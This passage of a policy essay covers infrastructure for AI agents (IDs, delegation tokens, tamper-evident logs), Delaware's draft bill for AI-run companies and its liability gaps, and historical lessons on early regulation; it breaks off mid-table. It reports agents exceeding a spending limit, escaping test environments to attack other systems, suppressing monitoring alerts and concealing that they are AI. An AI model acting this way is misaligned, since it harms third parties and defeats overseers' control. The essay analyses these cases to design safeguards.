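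The usual remedy for this kind of friction is disclosure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, unless it is obvious. Such a rule would have helped the job applicants in San Francisco, because Luna, the shop-managing agent, didn't always tell them it was an AI when it interviewed them. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent's website already identified it as an AI. He needed to know who was running it. Someone eventually came forward as the operator and denied ordering the attack, but stayed anonymous, so he still had nobody to hold to account.

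### How agent IDs work

Alan Chan and his co-authors give the fullest list of remedies in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They argue that agents need shared systems outside themselves, much as online shopping needed secure connections to protect card numbers. Some systems would connect an agent's actions to a person. Others would shape how agents interact, for example by giving them a separate channel into a website, which the site could slow or close without shutting people out. A third group would help people report and undo harmful actions.

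An agent ID labels one running copy of an agent and can include information such as which company operates it and what tests it has passed. A name alone would be easy to fake, so the ID relies on a pair of digital keys. The operator's software signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A registry lists each public key and the person or company answerable for it.

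The ID establishes who is acting but not what they may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a delegation token, a second signed document in which the user states that a particular agent may act for her, within set limits and until a set date. The design extends the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons, which already let people give one service limited access to another.

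The system also needs logs of what the agent did. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it to reveal tampering. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. Agents must also be unable to edit or disable the logs. According to California's complaint, OpenAI found in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

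NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how far existing standards for logins and access can identify agents, limit their powers and record their actions. The paper concentrates on agents inside organisations, where one employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Dealing with strangers' agents is harder, because the arts fund and its applicants would have to trust the same registry.

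### One order with and without an ID

An ID would have made a large difference to the café whose agent signed a $30,000 contract for coffee beans despite a $2,000 limit.

| Step | Without an ID | With an ID and a delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts the roaster. | It claims to act for the café, and the roaster can't check. | The roaster checks the signature and finds the café and the agent's operator in the registry. |
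| It orders $30,000 of beans. | The roaster accepts, unaware of the limit. | The token shows a $2,000 limit, so the roaster's software refuses or asks the owner to approve. |
| The agent starts ordering from other roasters. | The owner has to find and warn each of them. | She cancels the token once, and every roaster that checks it turns the agent away. |
| The two sides disagree about what happened. | Each has its own e-mails. | Both have signed records of the order and the limit. |

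Most of the benefit comes at the second step, before anyone has lost money. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on a person paying attention, unlike the approval requests that most of Anthropic's testers clicked through. But it doesn't test whether an order is sensible. If the owner had typed $200,000 by mistake, or the agent had bought terrible beans for $1,900, every signature would still have been valid.

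IDs would have helped much less with the intrusions. An agent that has left its test environment has no reason to present an ID, and its victim may not know there is anything to check. Logs were more useful, since Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its records. IDs are suited to the much larger number of agents whose owners want others to trust them. Dealing with break-ins requires secure testing, good records and a duty to tell the victims.

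### Privacy, evasion and exclusion

If an agent showed the same ID everywhere, companies could combine their records and link what its owner buys at the pharmacy to what they buy at the bookshop. A registry could partly follow the model of number plates, which any witness can write down but only certain authorities can match to a driver's name. It would make the agent's number public and release the owner's name only on a court's order. That would protect people from shops, but not from a government that wants to know who has been sending complaints about it.

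An institution can count people without knowing their names. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person only one credential, and the holder's device uses it to create a different pseudonym for each website. The air quality agency would see the same pseudonym if someone commented twice, but it couldn't match it with the one she used at arXiv. This handles overload better than a named registry because it supports a limit per person and collects very little information.

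People could still sell or lend their credentials. Suppose someone wants to post 1,000 agent-written papers a month under a cap of two per person. He needs 500 credentials, which at $10 each cost $5,000 a month, or $5 a paper. If his agent writes a paper for $2, the cap raises his cost to $7. The added cost makes up for some of the effort that agents removed, and may be enough to stop a researcher padding his list of publications. An industry group could easily afford $200,000 for 20,000 comments, but it would have to recruit 20,000 people, any of whom might talk to a reporter.

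Exclusion is the most serious objection. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Replacing documents with personal recommendations creates a different barrier. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic e-mail address used to be enough. A talented outsider who knows nobody may be unable to get one, even though a well-connected author of weak papers easily can.

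Institutions can reduce the risk of exclusion by asking for an ID only when an agent spends money, files a claim or changes a record, and by letting anyone's agent read public pages without one. People without credentials would also need another channel, one that agents can't flood. That probably rules out a telephone line, since agents already make calls. A staffed counter in a library or post office would be slower and more expensive, but it would let someone with no papers make a complaint.

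## Does a legal form for AI-run companies make them answerable?

An agent ID can lead a victim to the company responsible for an agent, but that company may have no money. The problem matters most in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The state is considering a new type of company managed by an AI agent. Its owner would have limited liability, so it could lose what it put in but wouldn't owe the company's debts. The new form would help victims only if the company had to hold enough money to compensate them, or if they could claim compensation from the owner when it didn't.

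The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June, sets out the details of the new type of company, called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, when Quinn checked. Lawmakers will probably consider it after they return in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Because the bill includes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

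### What the bill would allow

An AIC would have one owner, and an AI agent would manage it "without routine human supervision or intervention". It could run any lawful business except banking, and it could sign contracts, hold property, sue and be sued. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When a reporter asked if that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a real company would try it.

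At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox. The applicant, which would become the AIC's owner, would have to be a company or other entity formed in Delaware, so an individual would have to set up an ordinary company first. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. If the state took the full six months allowed to start the sandbox, the last tests could end on the day the law expired. The final report would not be due for another six months, so legislators might have to decide whether to extend the law without it.

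The bill's definition of a customer or supplier leaves out individuals. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell to a hotel chain but not to a hotel guest, and a shop like Andon Market couldn't serve the public. This may be unintended, because the bill also provides for consumer protection complaints.

Before any deal, the AIC must give the other side its owner's name and contact details. It must also disclose that the owner is protected from liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. Anyone who then goes ahead accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, will hear any lawsuit about the deal. A supplier who reads the notice can ask for payment in advance. But the notice can't help a company whose computers the agent breaks into, since that company never chose to do business with the agent.

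### Who would oversee the tests

A committee with ten voting members would admit applicants. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair it, appoint two of the ten and run the programme from day to day. The attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also vote, and the governor would choose the other four members. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on each application.

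Each applicant would list the state laws, regulations and licences it wanted the committee to waive. Any agency that enforces one of those rules could veto the waiver, and criminal and consumer protection law would always apply. Two members of the state committee that proposed the bill told Spotlight Delaware they couldn't foresee which waivers companies would want.

The applicant must swear that it can shut down its agent when the test ends, and earlier if the state orders it. It must also describe its emergency measures, but the bill doesn't require a demonstration. OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator would be wise to watch a shutdown before relying on the applicant's oath.

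The agent must keep a signed record of every action, and the owner must keep those records for at least two years after the test. Yet some victims of a dissolved AIC would have three years to sue, so the logs could be gone before they do. The public wouldn't see the records that companies give the state, because the bill exempts them from Delaware's freedom of information law. The public would instead depend largely on the committee's published reports, although Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI Commission, had promised a sandbox with the public "involved from the start", according to Government Technology.

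Courts would have little power over the committee. Nobody could appeal against its decision to admit a company, and a company that the Secretary of State suspended could appeal only to the committee she chairs. A creditor could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or broke the law, but a rival or a neighbour who merely feared harm could not.

Those limits give a lot of power to an office with a stake in the result. Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to that revenue. Her interest is a good reason to let a court review the committee's decisions, though it doesn't make the proposal bad.

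### When the owner would have to pay

The owner's protection depends mainly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". To qualify, an AIC must be able to stay in business, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for the kind of work it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including those that depend on future events, by more than a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or securities it can quickly sell. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the bill gives no figure, so nobody can yet tell how much money an AIC would have to hold.

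If an AIC met these conditions when its agent caused harm, a victim couldn't make the owner pay just because the owner controlled the company. The owner would still be liable in several situations:

- It used the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law. The bill defines this to include conduct that the owner should have known was of a prohibited kind.
- It let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.
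- Some other law makes it liable for its own conduct. An owner who carelessly removed an agent's spending limit could probably face a negligence claim.

These exceptions are broader than the usual summary, in which the owner pays only for fraud or for starving the company of capital.

The bill also addresses the difficulty of proving what software knew or intended when suing over it. The law would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences a careful person would have foreseen. If an AIC's agent signed an illegal contract, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent nearly did, the victim wouldn't need to show that the agent had the law in mind. This is the most useful part of the bill for victims, although it helps them against the company and not directly against its owner.

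The owner's duty to add money is the hardest provision to interpret. The owner must contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose a court orders an AIC with $2 million to pay a victim $10 million. Read literally, the duty would require the owner to supply the missing $8 million and then restore the minimum capital. But another section protects the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Depending on how the two sections are read together, either the owner has almost no protection after a large accident, or the duty to add money stops just when a victim needs it.

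Legislators should choose between those readings before they vote. Even the reading that favours victims may leave them unpaid, because the owner must itself be a company and can run out of money too. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the bill doesn't clearly require them to remain so. In most cases the AIC would also have to cover its owner's costs in lawsuits over the owner's role, which would leave less money for victims.

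### The case for a legal form

Patibanda-Sanchez made the public case for the bill with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the framework. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They add that the corporation and later variations on it were controversial when they were new.

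An AIC would help victims who now have no one to sue. If the agent that signed for $30,000 of coffee beans had belonged to an AIC, the roaster would have had a registered company to sue, an owner's name and a signed log. But in many such situations, the roaster could already sue the café under agency law. Putting an AIC between them would give the roaster a clearer claim against a company with limited funds, while weakening its claim against the café that set it up.

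Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn that if the United States offers no home for autonomous businesses, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. That is a fair objection to a complete ban, which would be hard to enforce, but Delaware could decline to create AICs without banning anything. Companies with human managers can already let agents do most of the work, as Andon Labs does in San Francisco. People who want to hide from courts are also unlikely to apply for a programme that requires a named owner, a log and an oath.

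Companies that value the protection from liability are the most likely to apply. Zeberkiewicz described that protection as the incentive to enter the sandbox. In effect, Delaware would trade it for information about how AI-run companies behave. The trade could be worthwhile for a few small tests, since nobody has much evidence about such companies yet. It would be much less attractive if thousands of companies got the same protection before the state had learned anything.

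### Objections to machine-run companies

David Hoffman, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the bill looked like "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that owners would outsource liability. Christopher Bruner, a legal scholar at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for the harm AI-run companies might do. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wants to define where liability lands, not to shield anyone from it. The bill does both, so the unclear duty to add money matters a great deal.

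On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's role. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer warned his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. It also quotes Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, who considers the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. Comer's question about industry is reasonable, because Delaware's Department of State wouldn't tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

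Ordinary companies have long given their owners limited liability. An AIC is more unusual in having no human manager. If the manager of an ordinary company commits fraud, the victims can sue him personally and a court can send him to prison. Hoel and Aguirre, who also oppose AI personhood, object to what they call machine corporations partly because such companies can copy themselves and can't be jailed. A fine is a poor substitute for prison if the company can't pay it, and an agent may not care about money as a person does.

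The sandbox would somewhat limit copying, because every test needs its own application and one AIC can't own another. But the bill doesn't clearly stop an AIC from setting up an ordinary company that then applies to own a second AIC. The committee could refuse that application if it asked who controlled the applicant.

### How splitting a company shifts the loss

Zucca, another critic, adds that an owner could split one business into many companies, and that the agents in those companies could all share a defect. In an invented example, a business holds $2 million in capital and has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The average harm is $500,000 a year (5 per cent of $10 million). If limited liability protects the owner, the owner loses an average of only $100,000 a year (5 per cent of $2 million), and victims bear the other $400,000.

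Now the owner divides the business into ten companies. Each has $200,000 in capital and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the same $10 million of harm. The average harm from all ten is still $500,000. But an accident in one company now costs the owner only that company's $200,000:

10 × 0.005 × $200,000 = $10,000

The owner's average loss has fallen by 90 per cent, although the business is just as dangerous and the owner has invested the same amount. Adding nine more AICs would save $90,000 and cost $9,000 in Delaware's annual tax, plus application fees.

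Splitting also weakens the owner's reason to be careful. Suppose a better safety check costs $40,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident. It prevents $250,000 of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. The owner of the single company would buy it because it cuts their own loss by $50,000. The owner of the ten companies would save only $5,000, so they would have no financial reason to buy it.

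If all ten companies run on the same model, a single fault might make them all fail together. In the extreme case, there would be no accidents in 199 years out of 200, and in the other year the ten companies would together cause $100 million of harm. The average annual loss would be unchanged, but in that year the companies would have only $2 million in total capital to pay the claims.

Delaware's committee could block an obvious split, since it would see ten applications from one owner. A court could also decide that $200,000 was too little capital for a business that might cause $10 million of harm, and the owner would then lose part of its protection. The simplest safeguard is the minimum capital requirement. If every AIC had to hold $2 million, the ten companies would need $20 million in total, and the owner's average loss would return to $100,000. Victims would still bear the remaining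 $400,000, and small firms with harmless products would struggle to raise the money.

### Compulsory insurance and developer liability

Compulsory insurance could cover the gap without tying up so much capital. Delaware's bill makes insurance optional. If each company had to insure against the full $10 million, and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out, one company and ten companies would cost the owner the same. The owner would also have a reason to buy the safety check if the insurer lowered the premium by up to $250,000 in return.

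The required insurance cover has to match the possible harm. The table compares the owner's average yearly cost under several rules, assuming that premiums equal expected payouts and that courts can collect whatever the owner owes.

| Rule | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability only | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 million minimum capital for each company | $100,000 | $100,000 |
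| $1 million of insurance for each company, on top of its capital | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurance for the full harm | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer pays what the company can't | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner pays the full harm | $500,000 | $500,000 |

With only $1 million of insurance cover, the owner still saves $90,000 by splitting the business. A legislature that set the figure low to keep premiums down would leave the incentive to split unchanged.

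Insurers may also be unwilling to sell enough cover. They can insure houses cheaply because few burn down on the same day, but agents that share a model could fail together, so an insurer of thousands of AICs could face all their claims at once. It would also have little claims history to price from. The sandbox could help produce that history, but the bill doesn't list insurers among those with whom the state may share companies' records.

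Delaware's presumption that an agent intended every foreseeable consequence of its acts might also give insurers grounds to refuse claims, because liability policies often exclude harm that the customer intended. Legislators could prevent this with one sentence limiting the presumption to claims by victims.

Developer liability is better suited to shared defects. The developer can fix a model once for every company that uses it, and it usually has more money than a new AIC. Its liability also doesn't fall when its customers split their businesses. In the example, the developer would pay an average of $400,000 a year with one company and $490,000 with ten. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft law to make it easier to sue AI developers.

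But developers don't choose how much authority an owner gives an agent, or what business it runs. If developers always paid the difference, a careless owner would bear only a small part of the cost, unless developers charged that owner more. This rule also wouldn't work well where the developer had released a model for anyone to download. It would be fairer to make developers pay for losses caused by defects in the model, and owners pay for losses caused by the instructions, permissions and supervision they chose. AB 316, the California law on AI defences, would stop either from simply blaming the agent, but a court would still have to divide the loss between them.

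### A responsible human for every company

The other remedy is to require a natural person to control every company. Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would partly do this. According to reports in July 2026, the bill still required a human representative and a promoter (the person or business that sets up the company) with unlimited liability. Unlike the owner of an AIC, an Argentine promoter would owe the whole $10 million in the example and would gain nothing by splitting the business.

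Unlimited liability deters some useful businesses as well as dangerous ones. A promoter with $3 million in savings might refuse to risk it all on a venture with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, even if the venture would create far more than $500,000 of value a year. Companies have limited liability largely because investors wouldn't otherwise put money into risky projects they don't run. A promoter could insure against the risk, but only if insurers would sell the cover.

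Requiring a responsible human can also create a market in people who lend their names. Suppose a man with $50,000 in savings accepts $5,000 a year to be the responsible person for the business in the example. Each year he has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, an average loss of $2,500, so on average he comes out ahead. After an accident, the victims would get his $50,000 towards a loss of $10 million, and the people who had taken the profits would keep them.

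Company law already has the problem of directors who don't run their companies. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held thousands of directorships in companies they mostly had no part in running. Being such a director would be even easier at an AI-run company, because the agent could prepare all the paperwork for the director to sign. The threat of prison might discourage some people from taking the role, but it would be unfair to imprison someone for a crime they didn't know about and couldn't have stopped.

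Argentina's division of roles offers a partial answer. If the promoter keeps unlimited liability, he or she can't escape it by hiring a representative with little money. Regulators would still need to check that the promoter is the person who profits and has enough money or insurance to pay.

Delaware could adopt a version of this without abandoning limited liability. Its bill requires each applicant to name an individual as a point of contact, but gives that person no duty to supervise the agent. Legislators could require the contact to have access to the logs and the power to shut the agent down, and could cap the number of companies one person may serve. It could then be fair to hold the contact responsible for ignoring a warning in the logs, while compulsory insurance would pay for accidents that nobody could have caught.

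## Do early arrangements harden, and do early rules last?

Delaware's draft law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. The expiry date protects people from a mistaken rule only if legislators are still willing to let the law lapse. The wider case for setting rules before deployment also depends on two conditions: arrangements must be hard to change later, and early rules must be good or at least easy to repair.

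Some well-documented cases help to test whether early arrangements harden and early rules last, because they ended so differently. Leaded petrol took half a century to remove, while regulators began to fix a fault in American share trading within weeks. Of three early rules, one lasted, one was loosened as evidence came in, and one became a standard example of an excessive rule. Cases picked for their endings can show how arrangements harden, but not how often. Even a random sample of three rules would prove little. If only 37 per cent of early rules lasted, about one in 20 such samples would still contain only rules that lasted.

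### How cars came to depend on lead

Collingridge's example of entrenchment in *The Social Control of Technology* was lead in petrol. In the early 1920s, petrol ignited too soon in a powerful new General Motors engine, a fault called knocking. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound prevented this. Blending alcohol into the petrol also worked, and Midgley had praised it in 1921, but lead was likely to be much more profitable.

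Experts saw the danger of leaded petrol at once. About a dozen workers died making the lead additive, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might change the answer and asked for more research. The government never did that research, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold lead paid for all the studies.

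This was in effect a staged trial, and it failed because lead builds up in the body over years. Leaded petrol had at least 70 per cent of the American market by the mid-1930s.

Car makers then designed engines for the petrol on sale, and refiners used lead to make the petrol those engines needed. An engine that compresses its fuel more gets more power from it, but needs high-octane petrol, which resists knocking. The US Department of Energy shows octane and compression rising together in the United States from the 1920s to the 1970s. In 1978 a British minister told Parliament that high-octane fuel became "progressively more difficult and expensive to produce" with less lead (Hansard, 1978).

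Waiting didn't settle the science either. In *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a thesis that Collingridge supervised, McEvoy (1979) judged the evidence on low exposures inconclusive 54 years after Henderson's warning. McEvoy suggested treating the cost of cutting lead as an insurance premium. A government that waits for the answer also has to fund independent research to find it.

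American regulators eventually ordered cuts to the lead in petrol in 1973, and from 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so car makers now needed unleaded petrol. Older cars could use leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them. Compression ratios later rose further because engineers found other ways to prevent knocking, which suggests that cars had never depended on lead as much as people thought. The delay in removing lead did far more damage than removing it did. At its peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into American air.

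### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes called this kind of inertia technological momentum. In his theory, people can shape a technology fairly freely while it is young, but it increasingly shapes what they do as it matures. The momentum comes from careers, skills and investments as well as machines.

Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. Its engineers then looked for other uses for their plants and expertise, and by the late 1920s they were making petrol from coal. Cheap oil made that petrol unprofitable. In December 1933 IG Farben, the group BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. On Hughes's account, the commitments the company had built up over two decades help to explain the deal. Such momentum can make a choice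 much more likely without making it inevitable.

Economists describe similar forces. Slides by Pearson (2016) list four that Brian Arthur identified, all of which could apply to agents:

- **Scale:** each task costs less as agents do more of them.
- **Learning:** firms get better at delegating work.
- **Adaptation:** people plan around a technology they expect to last.
- **Network effects:** an agent is more useful if other people's agents use the same protocol.

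Pearson adds that the economist Douglass North applied this reasoning to institutions too. A poor standard for agent IDs would therefore become harder to replace as more shops adopted it.

Expectations can begin to entrench a technology before anyone depends on it. Genus and Stirling describe an example in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners built too many power stations because a shortage seemed worse than a surplus. Customers got used to plentiful electricity, so demand grew and the forecasts of high demand looked correct. Similarly, a clinic that lets its receptionists go because it expects AI agents to handle bookings will soon need those agents.

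### A late repair that worked

The best counterexample is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading was already entrenched in American markets. According to the market regulators' joint report that September, a fund manager's program began selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures began to recover after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Many individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly sold for a cent.

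Within five weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute halt for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. In 2012 it approved a better system, which blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, and those halts stopped trading four times in March 2020. On one day in August 2015, the price-band system triggered almost 1,300 halts, which made some funds harder to price, and the exchanges later adjusted it.

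Automated trading was as entrenched as leaded petrol, but this fix was much easier because nobody had to give up trading by computer. Share trades passed through a limited number of venues under one regulator, which could require pauses at all of them. The exchanges had also used market-wide halts since 1988, after an earlier crash, so the fix extended a rule they already had. Payment networks could pause agents in a similar way, since a card company can freeze a suspicious account without knowing how the agent works. Agents that run on their owners' computers and never spend money would be much harder to pause.

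### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit on how long scientists could grow human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament adopted it in 1990. Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator. The streak is the first sign of the body's main axis, and after it forms an embryo can no longer split into twins.

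Warnock had a biological reason to set the limit on embryo research at around two weeks, but she wanted a number mainly because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). An inspector could check a laboratory's records without settling when life begins. Many other countries copied the limit.

The 14-day limit on embryo research lasted partly because it restricted almost nothing. In 1990 scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research*. Laboratories came close to the limit only in 2016. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped recommending it as a fixed maximum, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days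 has been relaxed* (2021). The HFEA, the UK regulator, proposed 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended 30 days.

Parliament hasn't yet changed the law, so the limit has lasted 36 years, but it has faced a serious test for only about ten of them. An early rule could hardly do better than this one did for most of that time, when it gave the public a guarantee while hindering science very little.

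### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might escape and infect people. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with guidelines. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stricter its containment had to be. Dangerous work required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and the scientists agreed to put off the most hazardous experiments.

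The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976. It began relaxing them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed advance approval. Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself.

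The NIH could respond quickly because its guidelines were conditions for receiving grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, and a statute would probably have taken longer to loosen. But private companies could choose whether to comply with the guidelines. The scientists had also written rules for themselves, and had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. An agreement among AI companies could be just as easy to revise, but outsiders would have good reason to ask what it left out.

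### The red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual example of an excessive early rule. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and shortened the distance to 20 yards.

The rules made some sense at first, because the vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines that damaged roads and frightened horses. But legislators had drawn the category so broadly that the law also covered the light petrol cars German makers began selling in the late 1880s. Motoring enthusiasts began to campaign against the law in 1895, and in 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour. It's hard to say how much the Act held back British car makers, since petrol cars were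 then only about ten years old.

Parliament passed the 1865 Act as a temporary measure, then kept renewing it in annual bills that extended many expiring laws at once. Delaware's legislators could do the same with a law on AI-run companies.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. Critics argued that it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

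The Commission didn't take up the idea of legal personality for robots. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that such a status was unnecessary, because existing people and companies could be held responsible for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said AI systems didn't need legal personality. The idea was easy to drop because it had never become law, so no robot had creditors who might resist.

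Rules on who pays took longer. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A separate update to product liability law covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so it would help someone injured by a faulty agent but not the roaster in the dispute over $30,000 of coffee beans.

### The EU's AI Act

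The AI Act is a test of whether an early law can be repaired. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the 2021 bill before the Act was published in July 2024. The Act's duties were set to start in stages.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, before the main duties for high-risk systems took effect. Rules for listed uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission hadn't yet asked for standards for general-purpose models.

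The amendment also simplified compliance for small organisations and banned AI uses such as making intimate deepfakes without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU only gave itself more time. That is somewhat harsh, because a delay can keep firms from spending money on rules that nobody can yet interpret. But the EU mostly moved dates, which is much easier than redrawing categories.

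The EU AI Act covers agents but has no separate category for them. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents. The strictest duties depend mainly on what the developer intends a system to do. An agent sold for screening job applicants is high-risk, but it is less clear whether a general office agent is high-risk if a user tells it to screen applicants. The chapter on general-purpose models helps a little, because it lets regulators consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when they decide whether it poses a systemic risk.

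The EU's Act is a product law, and its bigger gaps concern agents' dealings with other people, where many of the frictions arise. The Act doesn't require agent IDs, decide when an agent can bind its principal, or set terms for markets where agents deal with one another. It does require developers to let people oversee and stop high-risk systems, but that does little when a thousand agents each behave acceptably and together book every appointment at a clinic.

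### What the durable rules had in common

The embryo limit and the recombinant DNA guidelines were narrow, and laboratory workers could tell whether they were complying. The broader laws have been harder to fit to new technology.

| Rule | What it covered | How people could tell if they complied | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo limit | One kind of research | Count the days | Parliament |
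| NIH guidelines | One technique, in publicly funded work | Match the experiment to its containment level | The agency that issued them |
| Locomotive Act | Nearly all self-propelled road vehicles | Check the speed, crew and flag | Parliament |
| AI Act | AI across most of the economy | Often depends on intended use and unfinished standards | Mostly the Parliament and Council |

To last, a rule has to limit the right thing as well as be clear. The red flag rule was clear, since anyone could see when the flag was missing, but that didn't make it last. A limit on how much an agent may spend without approval would probably stay useful longer than a list of risky kinds of agent, because the amount of money at stake matters whichever model is running.

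A review date is also less useful than it sounds. The Locomotive Act outlived its purpose despite having an expiry date, and the embryo limit worked well for decades without one. The NIH guidelines improved because an advisory committee kept meeting to look at new evidence. A review of rules for agents would need a similar committee, and somebody obliged to publish the evidence before legislators vote on renewal.

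### The price of a wrong rule and of late change

In the calculation about shopping agents, a wrong early rule cost a fixed amount, E. The historical cases suggest that E depends heavily on how long the mistake lasts. If a wrong rule costs c a year for T years, and replacing it costs R:

E = R + cT

The embryo limit placed very little burden on researchers for its first 26 years. The NIH guidelines were a greater burden, but the agency started to loosen them after two years. The Locomotive Act became more of a burden as vehicles improved, yet it lasted 31 years.

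Suppose R is 8 million euros and c is 4 million a year, both invented figures. If the rule has an even chance of being wrong and waiting still costs 35 million, the choice depends on how soon legislators would correct a mistake.

| Years until correction | E (millions of euros) | Average cost of settling now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
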